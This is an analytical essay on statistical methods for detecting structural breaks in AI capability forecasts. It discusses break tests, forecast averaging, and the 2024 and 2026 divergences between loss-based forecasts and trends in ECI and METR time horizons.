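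This search makes breaks harder to detect. El-Shagi and Giesen (2010), in *Testing for Structural Breaks at Unknown Time*, simulated series of 100 observations with a break in the middle. Each break was just large enough for a test with a known date to detect at a given significance level. At the same level, even the best unknown-date tests detected fewer than 40% of these breaks. The CUSUM test adds up forecast errors and signals a break when the total moves too far from zero. It detected only about a quarter of the strongest breaks at the 10% level.

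They also searched for a break only between the 16th and 85th observations, since a test needs some data on each side of it. On a series of 20 AI models, a similar rule would exclude the latest three, the ones a forecaster most wants to know about.

AI series are much shorter than the ones in these simulations. Suppose a forecaster has 12 half-yearly horizon measurements that scatter around their trend by 0.2 in log10 units, a factor of 1.6. Partway through the series, the doubling time lengthens from seven months to 14, as in the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modeled for halved compute growth. If the date of the break is known and there are six points on each side of it, a test at the 5% level would detect the slowdown about 40% of the time. The chance falls to about 20% with nine points before the break and three after.

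Standard thresholds can also be wrong in small samples. *Testing for Structural Breaks in Small Samples* (2008) proposes simulating the threshold for each data set. For a trend in AI capability, the forecaster would generate thousands of unbroken series with the same dates and noise, find the largest test statistic in each, and set the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. This method performed substantially better than the standard one for most kinds of data with as few as 50 observations. It can correct the rate of false alarms, but 12 points still contain too little information to detect a break reliably.

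Another approach is to fit a line with a bend and penalize the extra parameters, here a second slope and the date of the bend. Two common criteria for this are the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the corrected Akaike criterion (AICc). With 20 points, the bend must reduce the sum of squared residuals by 26% to be preferred under BIC and by 29% under AICc. With 12 points, the thresholds are 34% and 60%. In a short series, the conclusion that the trend has broken can therefore depend on which criterion is used.

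A real break may also be too small to act on. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting*, found that discarding the data from before a break of known date improves a forecast only if the break changes the forecast by more than one standard deviation of its distribution. The change may have to be as large as three standard deviations when the date is unknown, because the forecaster can misjudge which data came after the break. In a large set of American economic series, breaks that mattered for forecasting were a half to a third as common as a standard test for breaks at unknown dates suggested.

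### Changing the forecast after an alarm

Hendry and Clements explain why averaging forecasts can help when a cause shifts. They simulated an outcome with two causes and gave each forecasting model only one of them. When the causes were positively correlated and one jumped, the model that omitted that cause missed the jump. The model that included it overreacted because its estimate of that cause's effect also included some of the other cause's effect. The two models' mean squared errors were 1.64 and 2.52, compared with 0.31 for the average of their forecasts and 0.34 for a combination using the weights that had been optimal before the jump.

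When the two causes were negatively correlated, both models missed in the same direction, and the average's error of 1.94 lay between theirs. After a compute slowdown, the chain and the trend could miss in opposite directions or in the same one. If the chain is built on the assumption that compute caused all past progress, it may forecast too low while the trend forecasts too high, so averaging would help. A chain in which algorithms keep improving at their old rate may forecast too high along with the trend, and would then be more accurate alone than averaged with it.

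If the alarm is false, moving to equal weights makes the combined forecast less accurate. Suppose the trend is normally the better forecast and has an optimal weight of 0.77, as in the example with a correlation of 0.5. When the gap is at the alarm threshold, equal weights raise the expected RMSE from 0.29 to 0.35. This increase is larger than on an ordinary date because an alarm occurs only when the forecasts are far apart, and the choice of weight then matters more.

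**Shortening the estimation window** to exclude data from before the break removes an outdated growth rate, but leaves few points for estimating the new one. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some older data can therefore give a better forecast. The next table gives the RMSE around the true trend, in log10 units, for forecasts from the 12-point series above, two years past the last measurement.

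| Situation | Line through all 12 points | Line through recent points only | Average of the two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth halved, 3 points since | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Growth halved, 6 points since | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| False alarm, last 3 points used | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| False alarm, last 6 points used | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

With three points since the break, the outdated line still forecasts more accurately than a line fitted to the new points alone. Averaging the two lines gives the smallest error after a real break in both cases, and after a false alarm it adds much less error than discarding the old data.

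**Correcting to the latest observation.** A forecaster can add the latest error to the next forecast, or start the forecast from the latest measurement rather than the fitted line. Castle, Clements and Hendry regard structural breaks as the main cause of forecast failure and recommend automatic corrections of this general kind. In Bates and Granger's utility data, Hendry and Clements found that forecasting changes from the latest value reduced the exponential trend's sum of squared errors from 84 to 59, a much larger improvement than combining the exponential trend with the linear one had given.

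Correcting a forecast by all or part of its latest miss works best when the level of capability has jumped. Suppose measurements scatter by 0.2 and capability jumps by 0.4, a factor of 2.5. Correcting by the full miss lowers the RMSE of the next forecast from 0.45 to 0.28, and correcting by half of it lowers the RMSE to 0.30. If there was no jump, the correction only adds the latest measurement's noise to the forecast, which raises the RMSE from 0.20 to 0.28 with the full correction and to 0.22 with the half correction. Neither correction adjusts the growth rate, so after a slowdown the error would still grow as the forecast extends further ahead.

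The correction also works for a compute chain. *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting* recommends combining a model's causal information with a method that adapts quickly after a break. Both forecasts in the opening example already include such a correction, because they start from the latest measured horizon.

A forecaster can use the probability of a break to set the weight on the trend forecast, rather than treating an alarm as proof. Suppose that weight should be 0.77 in normal times and 0.2 after a slowdown. If the probability of a slowdown is one half, the weight should be about 0.49, halfway between the two. If the alarm turns out to be false, the RMSE at the threshold gap is again about 0.35, compared with 0.50 if the forecaster had lowered the weight all the way to 0.2.

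Weights based on each forecast's recent errors, like those in dynamic pools of economic models, don't require an explicit probability of a break, but they react late. Hendry and Clements note that such weights can also favor a method that has done well only because no break has affected it yet.

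## Two cases of disagreement, in 2024 and in 2026

In 2024, the best AI models began to improve faster on Epoch AI's index and on METR's tasks, while OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed. In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times faster, but the capability measures stayed on their existing trend. Some compute-based forecasts use loss as a step between compute and capability, so in both cases a forecast of this kind disagreed with the direct trend in capability.

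### Capability rises while loss stays flat

OpenAI's base models got only slightly better at predicting text between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), as Mowshowitz notes in Don't Worry About the Vase. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, whose loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model.

Capability rose much faster over the same period. The first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, appeared in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score then rose by 14 points a year, while models without reasoning training gained only 6 points a year. ECI's units are arbitrary, but when Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which had nearly the same loss, corresponds to more than four doublings,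 or a horizon about 20 times as long.

Analysts disagree about exactly when the change began. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that ECI growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It also found that growth in time horizon sped up by 40% in October, which would have shortened a seven-month doubling time to five months. The estimated acceleration became larger with more data.

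### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more careful test, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
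|---|---|
| Straight line | A constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented line | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | Acceleration at a rate set by the fitted exponent |
| Exponential | Growth in proportion to its own size |
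| Hyperbolic | Growth that becomes infinite at a finite date |

Because time horizon was already in logarithms, the exponential curve means that even its doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch then tested the curves as forecasts, refitting them on an expanding window that added one model at a time. The first ECI fit used data up to June 2024, and the first time-horizon fit used data up to January 2024. Before comparing the curves, Epoch chose the forecast error over the six months after each fit as its main criterion.

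It also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can create an apparent acceleration. If companies release models more often, for example, a chart of releases can seem to speed up even when progress doesn't. In one version, it therefore drew a line between successive record-setting models and scored the curves on every day between them. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions.

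On ECI, time horizon and mathematics, Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line, and the reasoning split gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. It checked the ranking's stability by leaving out data points one at a time (or a tenth of the record at a time for daily data), which it describes as an approximate technique rather than a formal test.

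The reasoning split describes the break well, but nobody could have used it to predict the break, because in June 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to. The piecewise line is closer to what a forecaster could have used, because it finds a break without knowing which models belong to which group, but it also needs several data points after the break.

On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. That could explain why progress didn't speed up. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real break in the trend.

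The three measures that did speed up are not independent evidence, because they rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can easily apply reinforcement learning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the related objection that people design benchmarks in response to the models they have. ECI and time horizon could therefore share a measurement artefact, in which case their agreement would not confirm that capability in general sped up.

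### A lasting change or a one-off gain

For models released since 2024, time horizons have doubled about every three and a half months instead of every seven, which is nearly 11-fold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks moved the doubling time by less than 10%, so it can't easily explain a change that large.

One explanation is that the faster growth is a temporary effect of scaling up reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning uses only a small part of training compute, developers can increase it tenfold without adding much to the total. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, two tenfold increases bring it level with pretraining. After that, it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

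Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers indicated in early 2025 that they could keep up their rate of scaling for only one or two more years. Two years at the faster rate would leave horizons about 11 times as long as the old trend implied. If growth then returned to its old rate, horizons would stay at that multiple of the old trend.

The forecast for the end of 2028 depends heavily on which of these explanations is correct. From 40 hours in November 2026, the time horizon would grow to about 480 hours if it returns to doubling every seven months, or about 5,100 hours if the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest update continues.

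The slowdown has not appeared so far. The longest measured horizon doubled about three times between January and November 2026, although METR changed its tasks during that period. This doesn't rule out a limit on reinforcement learning, because faster progress in pretraining could have made up for the slower gains.

Another possible limit is *inference compute*, the computing power a model uses to answer. If longer time horizons came mainly from letting models write more, each doubling might become too expensive to repeat. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most recent gains probably have another source. A reader suggested checking whether the cost of running a model on a task doubles faster than the time horizon does. If it doesn't, a rising cost per hour of equivalent human work can't explain the trend.

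### Forecasts made before the 2024 break

Suppose that in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o with an ECI of 127, a forecaster had to predict the ECI of OpenAI's best model in April 2025. The direct trend adds 6 points a year. For the compute chain, the forecaster correctly expects loss to stay flat and predicts capability from loss alone. Both methods are simplified and use scores that Epoch calculated later.

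| Forecast for April 2025 | ECI | Too low by |
|---|---|---|
| Direct trend | 133 | 16 points |
| Chain through loss | 127 | 22 points |
| Equal-weight average | 130 | 19 points |
| Outcome (o3) | 149 | |

The average was worse than the trend because both forecasts were too low. Epoch's table of record-setting models gives o3 a slightly lower score of 147, which would reduce each forecast's error by two points. A chain that assumed pretraining would keep improving as before would have been wrong about loss, and it would have given about the same forecast as the trend, so averaging the two would have changed little.

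The chain's forecast in the table was 6 points below the trend's, which would have suggested a coming slowdown, but capability sped up. Outsiders could not have seen this gap at the time, because OpenAI did not publish its loss figures until November 2026.

The first useful warning came from the capability data. In September 2024, o1-mini scored 136.6 on ECI, with a 90% interval of 133 to 138, when the old trend implied about 129. Three months later, o1 scored 142.7. A forecaster who started from o1's score and still added 6 points a year would have predicted 145 for April 2025, two points below o3's score in the same table. Starting from the latest score would therefore have removed most of the error, even with the old growth rate.

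### Loss falls faster in 2026

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models. Two days later, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data for the 13 models, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. It fell by about 2% a year before the break and 14% a year afterward. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, more than it fell in the three years before February 2026.

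Standard scaling laws suggest that progress should have slowed instead. They have the form

loss = floor + A × (effective compute)^(−α)

where the floor is the part of the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and A and α are positive constants. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the part above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year. The yearly fall in loss therefore gets smaller as less of the removable part remains.

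For loss to fall seven times as fast from the same level, effective compute would have to grow about seven times as fast on a log scale. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow more than 16,000-fold a year, which is not credible. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, it would have to grow about 17-fold a year, which is possible for a short burst. Much of the puzzle may therefore be why loss fell so slowly before 2026.

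The sevenfold estimate is uncertain. METR later gave a range of about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute rather than date. Without that plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger training runs and how much from better algorithms.

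### Explanations for the faster fall

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI released several years of pretraining work at once. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could then have used computing power accumulated in the meantime to train larger models in quick succession. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. That is enough time for a large training run, which outsiders think takes three or four months. While gw does not claim certainty, gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

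If this explanation is right, loss should fall more slowly in 2027, once OpenAI has caught up. Suppose the nine months after February 2026 contained two years of delayed progress as well as their own. The 0.12 fall in loss over those months would then represent 2.75 years of normal progress, so the normal rate would be about 0.04 a year. Loss should return to roughly that rate, about a quarter as fast as in 2026. If the cause is instead a lasting improvement in research, loss should continue to fall much faster than 0.04 a year.

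**AI-assisted research** could be such a cause. Lorica reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of discoveries in training algorithms, perhaps as early as 2027. But AI is a less likely cause of the break in February 2026, because the models released around then depended on research from 2025 or earlier, when AI was less useful to researchers. AI could have contributed more to the models that followed.

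**A change of tokenizer**, the program that splits text into tokens, could have distorted the earlier part of the trend. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so the average loss per token rises by about 5% even if the model is no worse. A loss of 0.50 would rise by 0.026, which is more than the loss fell in a year at the old rate.

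An uncorrected change in 2024 could therefore have hidden real progress and made the trend before 2026 look too flat. That would exaggerate the acceleration, but it couldn't by itself produce a fall among later models that all use the same tokenizer.

The curve's shape may also be **a measurement artefact**. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that it reflects how OpenAI measured loss, although Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, but every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample affects all of them and is unlikely to create a sudden break between two groups of models. A more serious concern is that the test contains only OpenAI's own code. If OpenAI included more similar code in its later training data, loss on this test could fall much faster than loss on other text.

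### Why the capability measures did not break as well

If better base models make more capable AI systems, ECI should have sped up in 2026 too. It didn't, and neither did the *METR Capability Index* (MCI), METR's own measure. Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR propose a reason in a 5 December note, *Possible explanation for trend break discrepancies*. Models differ in how well they predict each token and in how well they use additional tokens to solve a problem. ECI and MCI let models write as much as they need, so both abilities affect the scores.

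If a task takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 97% of the time, it completes the whole task 54% of the time. If the model learns to check its work and catches half of its mistakes, its success rate rises to 74%, even though its base model is no better at predicting text. A base model that makes half as many mistakes would have the same success rate without checking.

According to Techkoll, the METR researchers think the balance between these two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models over time. This could explain both cases. In 2024, models learned to use more tokens well, and capability rose without a fall in loss. In 2026, base models improved faster, but the gains from using more tokens may have slowed.

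However, ECI would have stayed exactly on its trend only if the two changes had canceled out, which would be quite a coincidence. For example, suppose that before 2026 better token use added 13 ECI points a year and lower loss added 1. If loss then improved seven times as fast, it would add 7 points a year, and the gain from token use would have to fall to 7 to keep the total at 14.

Two other explanations don't require one. Lower loss on OpenAI's code may contribute so little to ECI that even seven times that contribution is hard to see. Or ECI's growth may have sped up, but by too little to detect yet. If token use had kept contributing 13 points a year, ECI would have risen by 20 points a year, but after nine months it would be only 4.5 points above the old trend. The 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score alone is almost 7 points wide.

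This explanation is still a hypothesis, and METR describes its notes as unfinished research with less review than its reports. Researchers could test it by giving old and new models the same limit on output tokens. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should have sped up less than ECI did in 2024 and more than ECI did in 2026.

### Anthropic's curves

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve alongside its ECI scores. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat. This fits the view that OpenAI was partly catching up.

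Kaplan writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability, including on ECI, with almost no change in loss. That matches what happened to OpenAI's models in 2024. It also means that a forecaster can't solve the problem by collecting loss figures from more companies.

Growth in Anthropic's own capability scores sped up, unlike growth in the industry-wide index. METR's assessment of the company used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

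METR thought AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it thought other factors had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had helped. METR ruled out the explanation that Anthropic had begun to scale up its training compute faster. It also warned that Anthropic's slow progress in earlier years, or training that fitted the benchmarks too closely, could have made the acceleration look larger than it was.

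dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, shows that part of the acceleration could be a single jump. He or she redrew METR's chart with a sudden rise when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. With the jump included, the slope afterward was about 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier slope, instead of 1.9 times. Over the next two years, the difference between 1.65 and 1.9 amounts to half a year of progress at the old rate. The data also have wide error bars, and dprkay considers it possible that the pattern is just noise.

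As nostalgebraist explains, Anthropic could have sped up in late 2025 without the industry's ECI trend speeding up at the same time. The industry trend includes only the best model at each date, which for a long time after the 2024 break usually came from OpenAI. A speedup at Anthropic could therefore leave the trend unchanged until Anthropic caught up.

Suppose the leading company gains 14 points a year and a second company is 4 points behind. If the second company speeds up from 7 to 18 points a year, the industry trend doesn't change until that company takes the lead a year later. The trend then steepens only from 14 to 18 points a year, although the second company is improving more than twice as fast as before. Forecasters who fit a separate trend for each company would see the change sooner, but each trend would have fewer data points and more noise.

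### Forecasts made before the 2026 break

Suppose that in February 2026 a forecaster predicts OpenAI's loss and the highest ECI score nine months later. In the direct trends, loss falls by 0.022 a year and ECI rises by 14 points a year. The forecaster also builds a chain that converts loss into ECI using the ratio of those two rates, about 640 ECI points for each unit that loss falls.

| Forecast for November 2026 | Fall in loss | Rise in ECI |
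|---|---|---|
| Direct trends | 0.017 | 10.5 |
| Chain, loss projected from its past trend | 0.017 | 10.5 |
| Average of these two | 0.017 | 10.5 |
| Chain, given the actual fall in loss | 0.117 | 74 |
| Average of that chain and the trend | | 42 |
| Outcome | 0.117 | Close to the trend |

All three forecasts the forecaster could have made in February were right about ECI and badly wrong about loss. The chain gave a good ECI forecast only because two mistakes canceled. It projected too small a fall in loss, then converted loss into capability at a rate that counted gains from reinforcement learning as gains from pretraining. With the correct fall in loss, the same rate gives an absurd ECI forecast. A backtest that scored only the final ECI forecast would have missed both mistakes, so testers should score every link they can measure.

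In February there was no gap between the chain and the trend that could have signalled a break, because the forecaster had fitted both to the same past rates. A gap would have opened only when new loss figures arrived. Researchers at OpenAI could have seen it early in 2026, starting with GPT-5.3, but outsiders had no figures until late November. The gap of more than 60 points was far outside any reasonable threshold, but it was mainly due to an error in the conversion from loss to ECI. Anyone who treated it as a forecast of a capability break would so far have raised a false alarm.

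A forecaster following Anthropic in October 2025 would also have had no warning from a gap between the two forecasts. Extending the trend in Anthropic's AECI scores for a year would have captured only about half of the progress that followed, if METR's estimate of 1.9 is right. Training compute did not start growing faster, so a forecast based on its growth would also have been too low, as would the average of the two.

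The 2026 fall in loss could still be an early sign of faster growth in capabilities. Raschka argues that pretraining provides the foundation for later gains from reinforcement learning, so developers may need time to make full use of the better base models. If ECI has been rising by 20 points a year since February 2026, it will be 9 points above the old trend by August 2027, a difference large enough to distinguish from the uncertainty in a single model's score.
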